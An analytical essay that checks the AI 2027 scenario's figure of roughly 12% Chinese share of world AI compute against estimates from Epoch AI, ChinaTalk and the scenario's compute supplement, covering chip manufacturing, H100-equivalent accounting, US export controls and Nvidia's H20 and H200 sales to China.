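# China's share of world AI compute and its domestic chip capacity in AI 2027

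## What AI 2027 says about Chinese chips, and the terms needed to test it

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from the unreliable software agents of 2025 to systems that outperform humans at every task by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They invented two companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, with its rivals three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the leading Chinese one and stands in for developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Much of the plot is about the race between the United States and China, which China enters short of compute, the computing power of the specialised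 chips on which companies train and run AI models.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 will certainly be wrong somewhere. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the aim was to be "as plausible as possible" at that level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to come true but less useful. AI 2027 presents its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. The passage on Chinese chips is set in mid-2026, within that period. Its figures come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), and Dean considers the estimates of how many chips exist and who has them relatively independent of the story. Readers can therefore check the chip numbers even if they reject the prediction of superhuman AI in 2027, and accurate chip numbers would be little evidence for the rest of the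 scenario.

### The passage and its claims

Under the heading "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up", AI 2027 gives two reasons for China's shortage: export controls on chips and a lack of support from the Chinese government. China maintains about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute by using smuggled Taiwanese chips, purchases of older chips, and domestic chips "about three years behind the U.S.-Taiwanese frontier". The older technology is harder to work with, and "supply is a constant headache". DeepCent does impressive work with what it has but trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese leadership then begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. AI 2027's summary puts 10% of world compute at that site, a figure easily confused with the 12% for the whole country.

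AI 2027 uses "Taiwanese" to describe where the chips are made, not who designs them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The word "older" is loose, because some of the chips China bought legally were new designs that Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market.

Evidence can bear on four statements in the passage:

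- China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026.
- It gets that compute by smuggling, by buying older chips and by making its own.
- The chips it makes are about three years behind the frontier.
- Its hardware is harder to use, and its supply is unreliable.

China's share of world AI compute matters most because it measures the size of China's handicap in the story. It depends on both the number of chips from each source and the speed of each chip. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, so China would have to more than double its own stock every year to keep a 12% share. If its stock grew more slowly than the world's, its share would fall even if it installed a record number of chips.

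The three-year gap could refer to how long ago Nvidia sold a chip of the same speed or to how long ago TSMC used a manufacturing process of the same quality. Dean's wording, "around 3 years behind Nvidia", suggests a comparison of chips. Testing the claim that export controls helped cause the shortage requires an estimate of what China would have bought and built without the controls, because a count of chips can't settle it.

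### How an AI chip is built

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, describes the main parts in a study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die, stores the data and moves it in and out of the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, whose thousands of fine copper connections carry far more data between them than circuit-board wiring could. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

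Logic dies begin as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc typically 300 millimetres across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A factory prints transistors onto the wafer and cuts it into dies. How densely it can pack the transistors depends on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser chips. Some dies are defective, and the yield is the fraction that work.

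Yield falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre dies work, the same defect density leaves only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working (0.7 raised to the power of 800/137). AI chips need a lot of silicon, so a factory with an immature process loses many of them to defects.

Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC fabricates nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which combines it with the logic dies using a packaging method called CoWoS. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, especially the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest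 features. China has its own firms at every stage, but they are behind the leading companies.

| Stage | Main firms outside China | Main firms in China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Logic die | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

A finished chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits output. A factory with spare logic dies but no HBM cannot ship a normal AI chip. Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The scenario's category of "domestic chips" is therefore less clear than it sounds, because part of what looks like Chinese manufacturing is foreign parts in a Huawei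 package.

US export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the equipment for making advanced chips. The limits on finished chips reduce what China can buy, and those on memory and equipment reduce what it can make. US allies also apply some of the memory and equipment limits.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

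One chip may do many times the work of another, so chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), with each chip expressed as a multiple of the H100. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold worldwide, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, which is 1,979 trillion.

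Take the Ascend 950DT, the faster-memory version of Huawei's 2026 chip. Its rating is about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e

A data centre with 100,000 of these chips therefore has about 51,000 H100e of compute.

Dean calculates the same unit from total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, for the H100 and 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, for the Ascend 950DT, so the ratio is again 0.51. The two methods usually agree because a chip can generally process about twice as many numbers when they are half as long. Dean's forecast can therefore be compared directly with Epoch AI's later estimates.

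They do differ in which chips they count. Dean counts a chip as "AI-relevant" only if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 units of TPP per square millimetre of die. That cutoff is just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021. The H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its rules in 2023, falls well short of it. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to some 224,000 H100e. That makes each one worth about 0.15 H100e, or a TPP of roughly 2,400. Yet the scenario's own tally of Chinese compute includes H20s. Applied strictly, Dean's definition would remove nearly half of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has legally imported. Including the H20 seems better, given that Chinese companies use it to run large models.

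The H20 also shows a problem with H100e, which measures theoretical arithmetic speed even though arithmetic often isn't what limits a chip. To generate text, a model has to read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory repeatedly, and a chip with slow memory spends much of that time waiting. The H20 has far less arithmetic power than the H100 but generous memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better of the two for serving models to users. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the H200 and the H100 contain the same logic die, so they have the same H100e rating. But the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of five and runs models better.

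The count also leaves out networking. Developers train a large model on tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from one another. When the US first restricted AI chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia responded with the H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links to other chips. ChinaTalk's tally counts an H800 as one full H100e.

Performance also depends on software. Even on identical hardware, the choice of program for running a model can change the output more than tenfold. Developers have spent years tuning their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, while Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its H100e rating implies.

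These errors probably make H100e overstate the performance of Huawei's chips and understate that of the H20, so it is hard to say whether it makes China's total look too large or too small. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index, against 2.6-fold for plain compute. But Dean, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk all state their estimates of China's compute in H100e, so it is the only practical unit for comparing them.

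An estimate of a country's compute stock, the total of the chips it holds, can include chips that are not in use. Epoch AI aims to count chips once a customer has received them, even if they are not running yet, and does not explicitly deduct chips that have worn out or gone out of service. It expects retirements to matter little because most of the world's AI chips are recent.

### Owning, hosting and using chips

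An American cloud company might install Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Those chips are part of "China's compute" if chips are counted by user, but not if they are counted by owner or location. The right method depends on the question, and published estimates use different ones.

Counting chips by owner gives the lowest figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. That leaves out smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent abroad. Ownership is a poor guide to who can build advanced AI in any country. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so they would have almost no share by this measure.

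Counting chips by location gives China a higher share. Epoch AI has also used customs records and production data to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% to the United States.

ChinaTalk counts all the compute that Chinese users can reach, wherever it is. Its central estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 14% of a world total of about 20 million. But roughly 1 million of the 2.8 million are chips abroad that Chinese users reach over the internet, and this is the shakiest part of the estimate. Without those chips, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure, which counts chips by location. Estimates of China's share of the world's compute vary between 5%, 10% and 14% in large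 part because they count different things.

The scenario's passage mentions smuggling, buying and manufacturing chips, but omits renting them abroad, which is neither smuggling nor a purchase. When Epoch AI studied smuggling in April 2026, US rules still generally allowed such renting, with some restrictions on users and uses. Dean does account for renting in the supplement, by assuming that China uses about half of the compute owned by the "rest of the world" category, much of which is in Malaysia and Singapore.

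The fairest test of the 12% is to count the compute physically inside China, including smuggled chips, and to count rented compute separately. For a Chinese company that wants to train or run a model this year, a rented chip may be nearly as good as one at home. Rented chips are less useful to the Chinese government in the scenario, because it wants to gather the country's chips at one guarded site and cannot move hardware out of someone else's data centre. The US government could also cut off access to rented chips far more easily than it could disable chips already in China.

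## How the AI 2027 forecast reaches a 12 percent share

Dean starts with all the AI compute in the world, divides it among its owners, and then estimates how much of each owner's compute Chinese companies use. China's compute in the forecast is a percentage of a world total, so both the percentage and the total need checking. In a footnote, AI 2027 instead adds up the chips that China smuggles, buys and makes, and gets nearly the same share.

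### The world's stock of AI chips

Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million H100e in 2023. Dean takes this to be 60% of the market, with Google's own chips making up most of the rest, so the world added 2 million H100e that year. If Nvidia's share stayed the same, the world added 5 million in 2024. About 2 million H100e existed before 2023, so the total stock reaches 4 million at the end of 2023 and roughly 8.5 million a year later.

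From there Dean multiplies two growth rates. One is the growth in a chip's computation per square millimetre of silicon, which has historically been 1.35-fold a year. Nvidia's plans fit that trend. Dean expects Rubin, the company's main chip for 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the computation per square millimetre after three years, or growth of about 1.35-fold a year.

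The other rate is the total area of silicon that goes into AI chips, which Dean expects to grow 1.65-fold a year. Logic dies don't limit it, because AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines in 2023. Packaging and HBM do. Dean expects the capacity for each to double every year, but then divides by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Together the two rates give:

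1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23

Dean rounds this to 2.25. The table shows the resulting world stock and, in the last two columns, China's figures at a constant 12% share, all in millions of H100e.

| Year | World production | World stock at year-end | 12% of that stock | Increase in China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 12.0 | 7.2 |

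The last two columns follow by multiplication from the world total and the 12% share, but they aren't Dean's own figures. To reach them, China would have to add more compute in 2026 than it held at the end of 2025, and then add more than three times that end-of-2025 amount in 2027. If Huawei supplied half of the 2027 increase with chips as fast as the Ascend 950DT (0.51 H100e), it would have to make about 7 million of them in a year.

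China would need slightly more new chips than this, because old ones go out of service. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so the world makes 25 million H100e in 2026 but its stock grows by only 22 million. China would need 12 percent of the 25 million, or 3 million H100e.

The figure for 2027 also depends slightly on AI progress in the scenario. Dean expects AI companies to have AI systems designing chips by then, so the forecast raises the assumed efficiency of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without this adjustment, the world would make about 55 million H100e that year instead of 60 million, and China's 12% would amount to about 600,000 fewer H100e.

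Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions it graded concerned compute, though its discussion does not cover China's share. If anything, Dean's total was low. Epoch AI equates its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million, compared with Dean's 18 million. With the larger total, China would need 2.6 million H100e to reach 12%, rather than 2.2 million.

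### From the world's chips to China's share

Dean lists only one group of Chinese owners, the "Big Four" of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Their share of the world's AI compute falls from 9% at the end of 2024 to 8% at the end of 2027. Dean expects export controls to make chips slightly harder for them to get, but expects poor enforcement and growing domestic production to prevent a larger fall. Other Chinese owners, such as DeepSeek, are not listed separately, so their chips presumably count toward the "rest of the world", whose share falls from 9% to 5%.

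To get from ownership to use, Dean adds the Big Four's compute to half of the rest of the world's, the allowance for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that smugglers send on to China. At the end of 2024 this gives:

9% + (½ × 9%) = 13.5%

Dean reports this as 14%. Under the same rule, the share at the end of 2027 would be:

8% + (½ × 5%) = 10.5%

But Dean's figure for 2027 is about 13%, and China would have to use the rest of the world's entire 5% to reach it. Dean writes that smuggling to other Chinese organisations makes the country's total "significantly higher" than the Big Four's. That might explain the difference, but the forecast doesn't include a figure for it. With a world stock of 100 million H100e, the missing 2.5 percentage points are 2.5 million H100e, more than 12% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

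The assumption that Chinese companies used half of the rest of the world's compute at the end of 2024 is also a rough guess. Their total share would be about 11% if they used a quarter of it and about 16% if they used three quarters.

This step also mixes chips in China with chips abroad. In its footnote, AI 2027 describes the compute behind its 12% as being "in China", but part of Dean's 12 to 14% is in South-East Asian data centres that Chinese companies rent. On Dean's assumptions, a count of the chips inside China would be lower. How much lower depends on how many chips in the rented and smuggled half are rented.

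### Different figures for the same share

The authors returned to the subject in *Why America Wins*, a follow-up essay in which the AI Futures Project answered readers who thought the scenario underrated China. They estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and they expected little change through 2027. That adds another figure to a list that was already inconsistent:

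| Where the figure appears | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, summary | to the end of 2027 | about 12% |
| Dean, share by user | end of 2024 | 14% |
| Dean, share by user | end of 2027 | about 13% |
| AI 2027, story | mid-2026 | about 12% |
| AI 2027, story | August 2027 | 10% |
| AI Futures Project, follow-up essay | 2024 to 2027 | about 15% |

Rounding could explain the differences between 12, 13 and 14%, but probably not the difference between 10% and 15%. In August 2027 the scenario gives American companies 70% of world AI compute and China 10%, which leaves 20% for everyone else, twice the essay's figure. The US government tightens its export restrictions that month, but too late to have reduced China's share by a third.

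By the end of 2027, the difference is between 10 and 15 million H100e. It seems fairest to read the 12% as an approximate figure in that range. A measured share of 10% or 14% in 2026 would then be only weak evidence against the forecast, while 5% or 25% would clearly contradict it.

### Counting chips by source

AI 2027 puts China's stock at 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. On a smooth path between Dean's year-end totals, the world would have about 27 million by then, so China's share would be 11%, close enough to the 12% in the story. The authors say where they expect the additional 1.5 million to come from:

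| Source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 and B20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

Huawei supplies more than half of the increase, so the forecast relies more heavily on Chinese-made chips than the story suggests by listing them last, after smuggled and older chips.

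Dividing the compute by the number of chips gives some odd values, including one for the Ascend 910C that looks too low. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter equates 1.1 million 910Cs with about 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Dean rates the Blackwell B200 at 2.5 times the H100, so a 910C would be worth about 0.8 H100e, twice the value in the table. Each 910C contains two logic dies, and the forecast's figure of two million chips may be a count of dies. The table may also discount the chip for its weaknesses in practice. If the figure means two million complete chips at their full rating, Huawei would have added 1.6 million H100e instead of 800,000, and China's share in mid-2026 would be about 14%.

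The smuggled chips, by contrast, seem overrated. A GB300 combines two Blackwell chips with an ordinary processor. At Dean's rating for the B200, the two Blackwell chips would be worth 5 H100e, so the 60,000 smuggled GB300s would supply 300,000 H100e, not 450,000. The newer Blackwell chips in the GB300 are faster than the B200 at some kinds of arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference.

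The legal imports include H20s, although these fall short of Dean's own minimum performance. A million H20s would equal only about 150,000 H100e. To reach 250,000, AI 2027 must have assumed that many of the legal imports would be faster chips, perhaps B20s, a weakened version of Blackwell for the Chinese market.

Without the H20s and the year's other legal imports, China's share in mid-2026 would be only about one percentage point below the forecast 12%.

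### The missing model of Chinese production

The LessWrong discussion began with *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, in which a reader complained that the forecast's section on compute production "basically completely ignores China." A Huawei paper on the CloudMatrix 384 had prompted the post. The system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can share memory and work on the same calculation. Large reasoning models need such systems to run fast, and until then almost no one but Nvidia and Google had built them. The reader added that Huawei's chips had been training language models since 2022, and that friends in South Korea had repeatedly found the omission unserious.

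Another commenter thought the system was important but doubted that China could make many of them. Huawei depended on imported parts for the 910C, including logic dies obtained through intermediaries, and had enough for about 1.1 million chips. Making more would depend on further lapses in the export controls or on progress at Chinese factories, where too many large dies were still defective.

Dean replied in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that the forecast did cover China's compute, including domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases, and still put China significantly behind in 2027. Dean thought the CloudMatrix did not change that, because it was only about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies, which were also investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Dean was much less confident about the 2030s, and saw a very serious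 chance that China would overtake the United States after 2030 if it mastered EUV lithography while American data centres ran short of power.

The criticism is right about the method. For the world, Dean considers wafers, packaging and memory separately and asks which will run out first. Dean does no similar analysis for China, and doesn't estimate SMIC's wafer output, its yield or Huawei's supply of HBM. Dean writes only that domestic production will ramp up through SMIC and produce chips "in large quantities". The only concrete figure is the scenario's two million 910Cs, with no explanation of where their dies and memory would come from.

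Leaving out Chinese factories hardly changes the world total, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but it lowers China's total a great deal. If Huawei delivered only half of the 800,000 H100e that the authors expected by mid-2026, China's share would be about 1.5 percentage points lower.

Dean's reply doesn't quite answer the reader's objection, which was about how many chips China can make. Cost and investment help determine how many chips Chinese companies want to buy. Taken literally, the figures in the reply also imply a share below 12%. If American companies spend four to five times as much as Chinese companies and get twice as much compute for their money, they add eight to ten times as much compute. With 75% of the world's new compute going to the United States, China would get between 7.5% and 9.4%. The forecast can be higher because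 Chinese companies get chips from Nvidia as well as Huawei.

### The argument from cost and spending

*Why America Wins* makes the same argument more fully. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without the export controls. According to public reports, they also spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. The paper concludes that the roughly five-to-one gap between the two countries will stay the same.

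Their figures actually imply a somewhat wider gap in new compute, if American companies pay what Chinese ones would have paid without the controls:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4

If the United States gets 75% of new compute, 6.4 times as much as China, then China gets about 12%. The total stock of compute grows so fast that new chips would soon make up most of it, so even if China held 15% at the end of 2024, its share would fall to about 12% by the end of 2027. The essay's evidence on spending therefore supports the scenario's 12% better than the essay's own 15%, although the inputs are too rough to distinguish between the two with confidence.

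It is harder to tell whether money or supply holds China back. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership commits fully to AI in mid-2026. If Chinese companies were short of chips mainly because they spent too little, government money should then raise the country's share. AI 2027 keeps the share roughly constant, which makes sense if there are few additional chips to buy at any price. But in that case, Chinese companies may have spent a quarter as much as American ones partly because they could not get more chips, so their low spending can't serve as independent evidence of the shortage.

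The AI Futures Project expected Chinese chip factories to make little difference by 2027. SMIC had lower yields than TSMC and made slower chips, and the project's authors thought China would need many years to develop an alternative to ASML's EUV machines. Huawei needed about twice the wafer and memory area to match one of Nvidia's leading systems, even with imported dies and memory, according to an analysis they cited of its CloudMatrix 384. They expected the penalty to grow if Huawei had to switch to dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT. They thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of US export controls stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced the controls strictly and extended them to more equipment and components.

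### Pooling China's compute

In AI 2027, China has at most a fifth of America's compute but stays within months of the United States by pooling what it has. The AI Futures Project points out that America's compute is spread among many companies. Google, which probably had the most, had about 15% of the world's total and did not use all of it for AI, while OpenAI had 5 to 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world's total, into a single national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20%, so its advantage is at most two to one.

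In AI 2027, a group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI compute in mid-2026. At first the companies share only ideas, because each is still finishing its own work. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide up tasks, so that one data centre might train a new model while another generates data for it. The rest of the country's compute does other work, such as recommending videos and posts, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be of much use.

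Over 80% of new chips go to the site at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The rest go elsewhere because some companies have already committed their orders to other purposes. The site has 2 million H100e in February 2027, or 40% of China's compute, and 5 million in August, or 60%. These figures imply national totals of 5 million and 8.3 million H100e, roughly 11% of the world's stock on both dates.

The share of China's compute that the project controls varies between passages. In the main text for August 2027, DeepCent has "almost all" of it. According to a footnote, DeepCent has the 60% at Tianwan and another 15% elsewhere, or 75% in total. Dean expects China to devote 90% of its compute to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, by the end of 2027. Since 90% of China's 13% share is about 12%, the forecast contains a second 12% figure, which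 is separate from the one for China's total share.

Dean also gives two figures for the portion of its compute that China devoted to AGI in 2024. In one passage it is 20%, which Dean converts to about 3% of world compute, based on China's 14% share. In another it is 40%, which would be 5.6% of world compute, but Dean gives 2%. The 40% is probably an error. If the portion was 20%, it rises more than fourfold in three years, so most of the growth in China's share of the world's AGI effort comes from redirecting chips rather than from acquiring a larger share of them.

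The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative, meaning favourable to China. It assumes that American enforcement of export controls stays poor and that China centralises almost completely by 2027 while the United States barely does. Relaxing any of these assumptions would widen America's lead. But the list omits others that could understate China's share if they are wrong, such as how much Huawei can produce and whether Washington will permit more chip sales.

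Pooling affects the race much more than China's precise national share does. If China's largest developer had kept DeepSeek's 1% of the world's compute, an American leader with 15 to 20% would have 15 to 20 times as much. In AI 2027, the White House considers giving the other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would give OpenBrain 50% of the world's compute against DeepCent's 10%. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise treats China's ability to centralise enough compute as more decisive than the national total. That total still limits how much China can pool. Even if it pooled all of its 12%, it would have less compute than an American company with 15%.

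## Foreign chips that China may buy or rent

AI 2027 expected China to legally import about a million weakened chips in the year to mid-2026, but Nvidia sold China very few. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. When it later let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and then the much faster H200, the Chinese government discouraged or blocked most purchases. Chinese companies instead rented Nvidia's best chips in other countries. US rules hardly restricted these rentals until November 2026.

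### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy the same AI chips as anyone else. That month BIS began to require a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and the H100 exceeded both. BIS's policy was to refuse licences by default, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

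A chip that did not meet both conditions could still be sold to China. Nvidia cut the link speed of its chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their computing speed almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and the H800. Engineers can partly compensate for slow links by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

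In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and the H800. BIS also set limits on performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) to stop companies getting around the rule by combining many small, fast chips. These limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

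Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just under these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370 (the limit is 2,400), and its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9 (the limit is 3.2).

ChinaTalk estimates how many of each chip China bought legally:

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China until | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.32 |
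| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |

Including a small number of AMD chips, the total is just over 460,000 H100e (range 395,000 to 570,000). ChinaTalk is more confident in this figure than in any of its others because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The H800 was on sale for a year at most, yet it supplied half as much compute as the H20 with less than a tenth as many chips. The 2023 rule therefore reduced the compute in each chip far more than the 2022 rule had.

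### What 1.5 million H20s are worth

The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100:

296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e

1,495,000 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

Nvidia achieved this reduction by cutting the chip's arithmetic speed without cutting its memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes a second for the H100. In memory bandwidth, an H20 equals about 1.2 H100s, and China's H20s equal almost 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure above.

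Which figure is closer to the truth depends on the work. Suppose a chip runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), it must read all 70 gigabytes of weights and perform about 140 billion operations. At the chips' rated speeds, this takes:

| For one token | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
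| Arithmetic | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower step determines its speed. For a single user that step is reading, and the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100. But companies usually serve many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each additional user. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users and is more than four times as fast at 200.

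Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read its stored record of each user's conversation. ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably the more powerful chip for running models is therefore right for long texts and small groups of users, but not in general. Training a model is mostly arithmetic, so the rating of 0.15 is a reasonable guide for training.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

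In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had set no limit on memory bandwidth, and the new requirement closed that gap.

The Trump administration reversed itself in July and promised to grant the licences. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the change "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Phenomenal World, 2025). But the reversal brought China hardly any chips. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in its latest quarter. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth the next quarter, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a financial research site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the Chinese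 market at about $50 billion a year.

Nvidia attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. At the end of July, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a sign that Beijing did not want Chinese firms to depend on the chip. From then on, the Chinese government limited legal imports at least as much as the American government did.

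### Permission to sell the H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200, rated at one H100e, has almost seven times the H20's computing power and faster memory.

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. For eligible chips, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip is eligible if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres exceed both limits.

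The permission came with several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and may send China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to them.
- The buyer must not put the chips to military use and must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to the text of the rule from BIS.
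- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The testing also lets the US government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, where they presumably incur a 25% import tariff, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

By May 2026 the US had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Reports put each company's limit at 75,000 to 100,000 chips. If all ten bought up to their limit, China would gain 750,000 to 1 million H100e, about twice what it had bought legally since 2020.

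### Why most of the H200s stopped in Hong Kong

Beijing must also approve each purchase. In August 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was making these decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong.

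Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. US export rules treat it as part of China, while Beijing can treat it as outside the mainland market that it wants to reserve for Chinese chips. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run so many chips, and a US licence to ship them to China doesn't allow the buyer to install them in Malaysia instead. Since November 2023, BIS has required a separate licence even for chips that go to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

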